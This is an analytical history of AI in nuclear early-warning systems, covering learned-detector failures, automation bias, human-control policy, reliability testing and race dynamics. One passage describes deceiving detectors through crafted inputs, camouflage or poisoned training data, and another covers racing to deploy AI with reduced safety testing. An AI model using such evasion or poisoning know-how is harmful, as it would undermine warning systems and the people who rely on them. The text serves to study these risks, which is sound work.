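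The engineer's hand-written rule would also have reported a launch, so learning did not cause this error. An engineer can correct the rule by tracing the mistake to a particular condition and adding another condition, such as the angle of the sun. Engineers usually correct a learned detector by adding reflections to its training data and training it again. Retraining may also change how the detector classifies other signals, so they have to repeat all the earlier tests.

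### How learned detectors fail

No country has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so no designer can train or test a detector on one. A program that always reported "no nuclear attack" would have been right on every day of the missile age, so overall accuracy is a useless measure. Designers can train detectors on many past launches, as Long points out, but most were tests of one or a few missiles from known sites. Satellites could observe real salvoes during Iran's missile attacks on Israel in 2024, though those missiles had a much shorter range than the ones in a nuclear attack on the United States would have.

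Simulation fills this gap with its designers' assumptions. A detector trained on a simulator based on the 1957 requirement for the Thule radar would have learned to reject meteors but not radar echoes from the moon.

Conditions also change after training. A rival may introduce a new booster, the satellite's sensor may age, or an unusual season may alter the clouds. The detector still produces scores, but an ordinary score does not show whether a signal is unlike anything in the training data. Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar signals, but they must decide how different a signal has to be before the check rejects it. If the check is too strict, it may discard a new type of missile.

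Confidence scores can mislead even when the signals are familiar. A detector's scores are well calibrated if, for example, nine out of ten signals with a score of 0.9 really are launches. Training sets often contain equal numbers of launches and harmless signals, because a detector learns little from data with hardly any launches. In such a set, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that the signal is a launch. If only 1 in 10,000 signals in service is a launch, the odds become

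99 × 1 / 9,999 ≈ 0.0099

or a probability of about 1%. Engineers can correct for this if they know how common launches are, but nobody knows how likely a nuclear attack is.

An opponent may also try to deceive the system, either by misleading the software through its inputs or by poisoning its training data, the two methods Hays lists. An attacker could search for a flight path or a form of camouflage that the detector scores as harmless, while someone who wanted to provoke a crisis could imitate a launch. Attackers can exploit hand-written rules too, but a neural network may respond to details its engineers have not noticed, so they may not know what to protect.

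Combining several AI systems helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose an infrared detector and a radar detector each mistake 1 in 100 harmless objects for a missile. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same object once in 10,000 cases. But if engineers trained both on the same simulated missiles, and half of each detector's errors come from a flaw in the simulation that makes both misjudge the same objects, they will be wrong together about once in 200 cases, 50 times as often. The sensors would still use different physics, as dual phenomenology requires, but their software could fail from the same cause.

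The Jamestown Foundation identifies two signs that a country has kept its checks separate. The first is that a separate algorithm assesses the data from each kind of sensor. The second is that officers treat the combined result as advice and do not decide to launch based on it alone. The foundation found few such signs in Chinese military writing.

### How people respond to AI advice

Automation bias, which the Patriot crews' training had encouraged in 2003, affects how many of these errors an officer would catch. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn studied it in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, published as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, presented with more or less confidence, and could change their answers.

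People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Harder tasks and more confident advice also affected people's willingness to change their answers. The results suggest that a short introduction to AI might leave officers more trusting than no training. However, the study compared people who already had different levels of knowledge and did not test a training course. Its participants were members of the public working on tasks with no lives at stake.

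Colin Holbrook and colleagues found a stronger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, volunteers briefly saw images of targets, decided whether they were enemies or civilians, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, volunteers usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

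Trained professionals can also be misled by incorrect AI advice. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, to diagnose six written cases using a language model. Half the doctors received correct advice throughout and scored about 85%. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored about 73%. The trial was small, and diagnosing a patient is very different from judging a missile warning. But these doctors were experts in the task and had more time than a warning crew would have.

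If officers accepted 60% of an AI system's false alarms, their review would remove only 40%, compared with the 99.9% removed by an independent second sensor in the illustrative calculation at the start of this history. Real officers would probably do better than the volunteers, since they train for the task and can telephone other command posts.

Besides trusting computers too much, people can make mistakes that correct computer data contradicts. Hays compares the danger of automated speed with the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, which killed 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A system that warned the captain of this contradiction might have saved the airliner. This supports using AI to check human judgements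 as well as to make initial ones.

An officer's ability to check a warning therefore depends on what the display shows. On the night of his alarm, Petrov had the satellite picture as well as the computer's assessment. An officer who saw only a combined score of 0.9999 would have nothing to check it against. Hays recommends software that explains its assessment, but acknowledges that this becomes harder as AI grows more capable. The explanation can also be wrong, so it cannot replace the original sensor data.

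### Faster warnings and their effects

The specialists who met in February 2026 disagreed about whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer overall, but they were consistently cautious about speed. One argued that slow responses can calm a crisis by giving diplomats and leaders time to talk. Hays objects that faster processing could lead officers to act before data arrive from the sensors needed for confirmation.

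AI could also spread an error further. Saltini and colleagues describe future software that might use a warning to update the list of targets and possible responses within moments of a launch. If the warning was false, the mistake would reach the people planning a response before the warning crew had finished checking it. This would make the system more tightly coupled, in Charles Perrow's sense, even if the new detector made fewer errors than the old one.

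Long suggests adding intelligence about a rival's submarine patrols and the readiness of its nuclear forces. The information is relevant, and American assessors already consider the political situation. But a crisis would make many of these signs look threatening at once. A program that treated them as independent evidence would count the crisis several times and could turn a weak sensor reading into a confident warning.

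These objections depend on how the military uses AI. A program that automatically cancelled alarms could miss an attack, and one that automatically raised them could start a false alert. A program that marked a possible reflection but left the original alarm on the screen would carry less risk of either error. It would also save less time, since officers would still have to judge the alarm themselves.

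### Policy on speed, testing and human control

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 prioritizes speed. The Federation of American Scientists calls it an "AI-first" approach that presents the adoption of AI as a race. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles to rapid use that officials should remove. It also says that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave exactly as its users intend. The strategy covers the whole department, and its reasoning makes more sense for office software or drones than for nuclear warning. A separate rule for warning systems would prevent officials from prioritizing speed there in the same way.

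General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, testified to the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to people.

The February 2026 specialists considered testing the most urgent gap. They noted that an AI model can be excellent at one task and unexpectedly poor at a similar one, so a general certificate of quality means little. The Federation's report proposes separate tests for each nuclear use, covering false alarms, deliberate manipulation and changes in performance over time. It also recommends testing officers and software together under realistic conditions, which would reveal automation bias that a test of the software alone would miss. Much of this testing would have to be done on secret systems that the companies building the most advanced models may not have access to.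 The Pentagon's independent test office, which has lost about half its staff, would struggle to do this work.

The report also warns of gradual changes in how the military uses a tool. Software introduced to sort satellite images or monitor a radar's condition might later influence warnings without new tests. Hays treats routine monitoring of warning sensors as low risk, but puts automated threat assessment by opaque or unverified models in the highest category. The same program could move from one to the other if its output were used differently. The report therefore proposes a new review and new permission whenever a tool takes on a more sensitive job.

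American law on AI in nuclear systems deals mainly with the use of the weapons. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 sets out a policy that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It mentions the functioning of weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the need for positive human action to carry out a president's decision, but it does not mention warning sensors by name. Congress did not pass a stricter bill, introduced in 2023, that would have banned federal spending on launching nuclear weapons through autonomous systems without meaningful human control.

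The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review goes further, promising to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could cover missile warning. Cotton repeated the promise in 2025. Saalman notes that the Trump administration did not publish such a review that year, which leaves the promise's status uncertain, though nobody has explicitly withdrawn it.

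In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the clearest commitment China had made on AI and nuclear weapons, but the statement did not define human control or provide a way to verify it. China's arms-control white paper of November 2025 returned to broader language and called for human control over "relevant weapons systems" without specifying nuclear ones. The 2024 statement remains in place, but the broader wording leaves outsiders less certain how China interprets it.

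Both countries could honour the 2024 statement and still launch on a false alarm. AI might select the signals, combine the sensor data and calculate the confidence that officers report, before a president makes the final decision without any recommendation from a machine. The president could not practically check that work in seven minutes. The American promise about "informing" decisions comes closer to addressing the problem, but a person who merely approved a combined score would satisfy its wording. To check the score usefully, that person would need separate reports from the satellites and the radars, and permission to tell the president when the two disagreed.

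## How much testing a warning system needs before it goes on duty

A president with seven minutes to decide cannot check how a warning system reached its conclusion, so engineers have to find its faults before it goes on duty. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, David Parnas (1985) argued that they could never do this well enough for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. The first task of SDI's software was to give rapid and reliable warning of an attack. Parnas, a software engineer, had helped to develop the battle computer program for the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft, according to The New York Times (1985). He resigned from a Pentagon panel on computing for SDI in June 1985.

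### Parnas's argument and the replies

Parnas observed that large programs become reliable through use, as testers and users find errors and programmers correct them. In Vietnam, programmers debugged military software in the field, leaving notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war would be over in an hour or so, and nobody could rehearse it realistically, so the Strategic Defense Initiative's software would have to work the first time.

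Testing also proves less about software than about most machines. If a bridge holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, engineers can be confident that it will hold 15, because small changes in load cause small changes in strain. But a program can handle inputs of 10 and 20 correctly and still fail at 15.

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, published its answer in December 1985. *Summer Study 1985* (1985) accepted that software faced "inflexible limits" in complexity and reliability, but proposed designing the shield around those limits. If the shield's parts needed little coordination, engineers could test a few of them and infer how the whole would perform. This works only if the parts do not share a hidden weakness, such as the single relay station whose failure cut Strategic Air Command off from both of its warning radars in 1961.

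*Computing for SDI* (1985), a note in the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, objected that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex program. Parnas had considered mathematical proof, but the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. A proof can show only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for SDI because the Soviet Union would choose the missiles and decoys.

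The dispute continued for years. In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found a significant probability that SDI's software would fail catastrophically. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* rejected that finding, but *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative*, a report on the programme's testing needs, found gaps between the technology SDI required and what it could expect to have.

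Parnas's argument applies fully to missed attacks but less to false alarms. Engineers can test for false alarms by running the system and waiting, but they have to wait a long time.

### What a clean trial proves

Suppose that false alarms occur at random, at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in a trial of *T* years is

exp(−rT)

A high rate makes a clean trial unlikely. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of one is the 95% upper bound:

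exp(−rT) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

| Length of clean trial | False-alarm rate that the trial rules out |
|---|---|
| 1 month | More than 36 a year |
| 1 year | More than 3 a year |
| 3 years | More than 1 a year |
| 10 years | More than 3 a decade |
| 30 years | More than 1 a decade |
| 300 years | More than 1 a century |

If the system gives one false alarm during the trial, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and it would take 47 years to show that the rate is below one a decade. When Petrov's computer reported five missiles in September 1983, the Soviet satellites had been watching American bases for about two and a half years without a known alarm of that kind. That record was only long enough to rule out a rate above about 1.2 a year.

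Similarly, a system must detect about 300 launches in a row to show that it misses fewer than 1%. At the Soviet Union's rate of 50 to 60 missile tests a year around 1980, that would have taken five or six years, and almost all the evidence would have come from tests of one or a few missiles.

Running several copies at once can shorten the trial. Ten radars at ten sites provide thirty years of operation in three years, if conditions differ between sites. Running the same data through ten computers provides little more evidence than running it through one.

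Another shortcut is to measure small errors, which are more frequent. Turner's example has 20.6 false detections an hour, so a month of operation would produce almost 15,000. That is enough to measure their rate to within about 2% and estimate the rate of false warnings to within about 20%. But this estimate holds only if the detections are independent.

Independent confirmation can achieve far more than a longer trial. Suppose that a satellite system and a radar system each complete one clean year, so that each probably produces no more than three false alarms a year. By Marsh's method, the chance that one of them starts a false alarm in a given 27-minute period is about 3 × 27 / 525,600, or 0.00015. Since either could come first, double false alarms would occur at most about

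2 × 3 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.0009 times a year

or once in 1,100 years. If 1% of the alarms had a cause that affected both systems, the figure would be once in about 30 years. Engineers therefore learn more from a search for shared causes than from another decade of watching either system alone.

### Very reliable software

Software engineers have studied the same problem in aircraft, where the requirements are much stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one chance in a billion of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would have to run for more than a million years to produce a single failure, and 10,000 copies running together would need 114 years. A limit of one false alarm a decade for a warning system is about 100,000 times looser and therefore much easier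 to test, but a trial of a year or two would still be too short.

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether engineers could save time by correcting each fault and projecting the improvement forward. In one program, the chance of failure for each input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

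Repairs bring diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the average time then expected before the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite a study of other large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

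Their formula for a person with no other information about a system is even less encouraging than the table above. After *T* clean years, the chance of another *t* clean years is

T / (T + t)

After one clean year, the chance of a second is therefore 1 in 2, and the chance of ten more in a row is 1 in 11. An engineer may have good reasons to be more confident, such as a simple design or long experience with similar systems. But much of that confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the trial, and other people can ask for the evidence behind them.

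Fast computers have removed part of the difficulty. Looking back at their earlier work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that it had become practical to simulate very long periods of operation. Engineers must still make sure that the simulator gives the software realistic data and that the program checking the software's output is correct. A million simulated years of a warning system's operation would not have protected against Petrov's alarm if the simulation left out sunlight on high clouds.

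### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the system does not change. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a bad repair can do unlimited damage, so engineers can regain full confidence only by running the repaired software for a long time. The American telephone network, which SDI's supporters had cited as a comparable system, illustrates the risk. Its switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until 15 January 1990, when much of AT&T's long-distance network failed for about nine hours. The company had introduced the fault in a software update a few weeks earlier.

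Suppose a warning system has run for ten years without a false alarm, which rules out a rate above 0.3 a year. Engineers then install an update with a 20% chance of containing a fault that causes one false alarm a year. On average, the update adds 0.2 false alarms a year, two-thirds of that 0.3 limit. Three years without a false alarm on the new version would reduce the chance that it contains this fault from 20% to about 1%, because a faulty version would have only a 5% chance of going that long without one.

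Updates to learned models are harder to assess, because retraining may change the response to any signal. Parnas distrusted 1980s AI for a related reason. Programmers built it by adding a new rule whenever they met a case the old rules could not handle, so its behavior was hard to predict.

Engineers can limit the loss of confidence by freezing the model while it is on duty and comparing each new version with the old one on recordings not used in training. If the two versions agree on many of these signals, engineers can extend some of their confidence in the old version to the new one, but this agreement is little evidence of how the new version will handle signals that neither has processed.

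Frequent replacement makes the problem worse. If every two-year tranche of American warning satellites carried substantially new software, each version would operate alone for at most two years before the next arrived. Even two years without a false alarm would rule out only rates above 1.5 a year.

### What each kind of test can find

| Test | Can reveal | Is likely to miss | Case it might have caught |
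|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying recorded data | Errors on known signals; changes caused by an update | Natural events nobody has recorded | The Patriot's clock error, in a replay lasting a day |
| Simulation | Overload and confusion during a large attack | Anything the designers left out | The risk of two targets being confused during a salvo |
| Injecting faults | How far a broken part or wrong message spreads | Faults nobody thinks of injecting | The NORAD chip that turned zeros into twos |
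| Shadow operation | Errors caused by the real background, equipment and daily routine | Rare events, mass attacks and behaviour in a crisis | The moonrise at Thule |

Replay can be very fast. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, could meet even the aircraft standard after 16 days of testing. Serious warnings are rare enough to suit this method. NORAD held 255 conferences on possible threats in 1983, and a computer could process the records of all of them in minutes. But repeating them a thousand times would not provide a thousand years of evidence, because the events would be the same each time.

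Injecting faults probably takes less effort than any other test. Engineers cut a cable, alter a digit or stop a clock, and watch what reaches the commanders' screens. Such a test could have revealed that Strategic Air Command's lines shared a relay station. But engineers can only inject faults they think of, and doing so is dangerous on a system that is on duty. Test data on live systems have caused several false alarms, which is why NORAD opened its off-site test facility in 1980.

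In shadow operation, the new system's crew records what it would have reported but has no connection for sending warnings to commanders. Analysts investigate every difference between these records and the old system's reports. This tests the entire chain, including parts that no simulator reproduces.

The chance that a trial of *T* years exposes a fault that appears at random once in *m* years is

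1 − exp(−T/m)

A one-year trial will almost certainly expose a fault that occurs once a month on average. It has a 63% chance of exposing one that occurs once a year, but only a 10% chance of exposing one that occurs once a decade. Shadow crews know that nothing depends on them, so a trial may not show how they would behave during a real alarm. The two systems may also agree because they share a sensor or a communications line, in which case both can be wrong.

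### Fielding now or waiting a year

Testing also carries a risk, because a country may need the warning before the trial ends. Officials can compare the expected harm of testing longer with that of deploying sooner. The figures here are illustrative, and I count a nuclear war as 100,000 units of harm.

Suppose that the chance of an attack this year is 1 in 1,000, and that having the new system would avert a tenth of the harm by deterring the attacker, saving bombers or giving people time to shelter. Waiting then costs

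100,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 10 units

Suppose also that the unfinished system would raise two false alarms in its first year, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a war. Fielding it now costs

100,000 × 2 × 1/100,000 = 2 units

For simplicity, both choices leave the country with the same system after a year.

| Situation | Harm from waiting | Harm from fielding now | Better choice |
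|---|---|---|---|
| No other warning; the alarm can only alert bombers | 10 | 2 | Field now |
| The same, but the alarm can lead to a missile launch, raising the chance of war to 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 200 | Wait |
| Bombers only, but an older system already provides 90% of the benefit | 1 | 2 | Wait |
| Missile launch possible, in a crisis with a 1 in 10 chance of attack | 1,000 | 200 | Field now |

The first two rows differ only in the chance that a false alarm starts a war. The better choice changes when that chance passes 1 in 20,000. Nobody can measure it that precisely, because six serious American alarms without a launch are too few to rule out even a chance of one in three. But governments can reduce the chance by limiting what an alarm can trigger.

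The result in the crisis row may not hold, because people are more likely to believe a false alarm when they expect an attack. If the chance that each alarm starts a war rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the loss from fielding now would be 2,000 units, and waiting would again be better. A crisis therefore makes it more important both to have some warning and to keep an untested system from triggering a launch.

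### Races between rivals

The comparison treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but in a race model each side's decision affects the other. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to skip a year of testing. Finishing first is worth 10 points, and finishing together is worth 5 to each. Each country loses 3 points for every untested system, whichever side built it, because both would suffer in an accidental war.

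If both countries test their warning systems, each gets 5 points. If only one skips the tests, it gets 7 and the other loses 3. If both skip them, each loses 1. A country does 2 points better by skipping the tests whatever its rival does, but if both skip them, both end up worse off than if both had tested.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed a fuller model in 2013 of teams racing to build advanced AI. Each team can reduce safety to go faster, and the winner's safety determines the chance of a disaster. More teams and greater hostility between them can raise the danger. Better information about rivals' progress can also raise it, because a team that knows it is in a close race has more reason to take risks.

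These models describe missile warning poorly. A faulty system harms its owner directly, by sending the owner's bombers into the air for nothing or leading the owner into a war by mistake. In the simple model, if an untested system loses its owner more than 5 points, testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Finishing first also brings little advantage. The Soviet Union's first warning radars entered service ten years after Thule, and the delay did not make them less useful.

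The pressure at Thule came mainly from the belief that bombers were vulnerable, and it eased when satellite photographs disproved the missile gap. A race model is more convincing for a missile shield or a powerful AI system, because the leader might gain a lasting advantage. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist writing in the Federation of American Scientists' report on AI and nuclear risks, expects arms-race incentives to undermine AI safety by encouraging rushed deployment and inadequate testing.

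Each side benefits when its rival's warning system works, because a false alarm in Moscow endangers Washington. This gives rivals a reason to help each other avoid errors, even while they compete in other ways.

### Rules for a staged start

Most sensible plans start with an advisory period, when officers see the new system's output but may not act on it alone. The Air Force tested its first DSP satellite this way in 1970 and did not rely on it for warning. The test caused no known alarm, but one satellite in the wrong orbit is limited evidence that advisory periods work. To limit automation bias, officers should record their own judgement before they see the software's output.

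A system's authority can then grow in stages. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems might start with looser requirements, as long as officials openly treated this as a decision about acceptable risk. A year without false alerts might justify letting a system alert bomber crews, if the military can tolerate up to three false alerts a year. But no trial of practical length could justify letting it trigger a missile launch without independent confirmation.

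The Soviet Union accepted its Oko satellites in stages, but the stages gave little protection because the military moved to the last one before the system was ready. Each stage needs a written test that the system must pass.

Independent testers need the power to delay a system as well as criticise it. The Soviet commission on the over-the-horizon radars used that power despite government pressure. American auditors warned the Air Force about NORAD's computers in 1978 but could not stop it from accepting them the next year. The Pentagon's test office, whose staff has been cut by half, can report that a system is unready but cannot veto it. Testers with a veto may hold up useful systems, since they rarely suffer for the delay. A time limit, after which a named senior official must accept the risk in writing, would reduce that problem.

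Crews also need to be able to switch back to the old system. NORAD used its backup computer this way in June 1980, though it had fewer displays. Russia could not do this in 2015, because its old satellites failed before their replacements were in orbit. Keeping an old system requires money and trained people, and crews have to practise switching to it, or they may discover during an alarm that the old equipment no longer works with the new sensors.

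Information about failures has often been shared incompletely or not at all. Before the attack at Dhahran, Patriot users received a warning but not the number of hours they could safely run the system. Secrecy hid other cases. In January 1978, a Soviet radar sent training data to the General Staff as a real attack, 22 months before NORAD made much the same mistake. Knowing about the Soviet error might not have prevented the American alarm, since NORAD already understood the danger, but it would have strengthened the request for a separate test computer. The Federation's report proposes channels for reporting AI incidents among the government, developers and military operators. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini regretted that even civilian industries had collected so little evidence about which methods produce reliable software.

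Rivals have had more success with launch notification. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before test-launching long-range land- or submarine-based missiles. When Russia suspended the New START arms-control treaty in 2023, it said it would continue to send these notices. Such notices help only if they reach the radar crews, which did not happen before the Norwegian rocket launch in 1995.

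Governments can go beyond exchanging notices and share warning data. American and Russian officers watched shared warning data together in Colorado Springs over the new year of 2000, in case the date change caused errors in either side's computers. In June 2000 the two governments agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow for exchanging such data, but it never opened.
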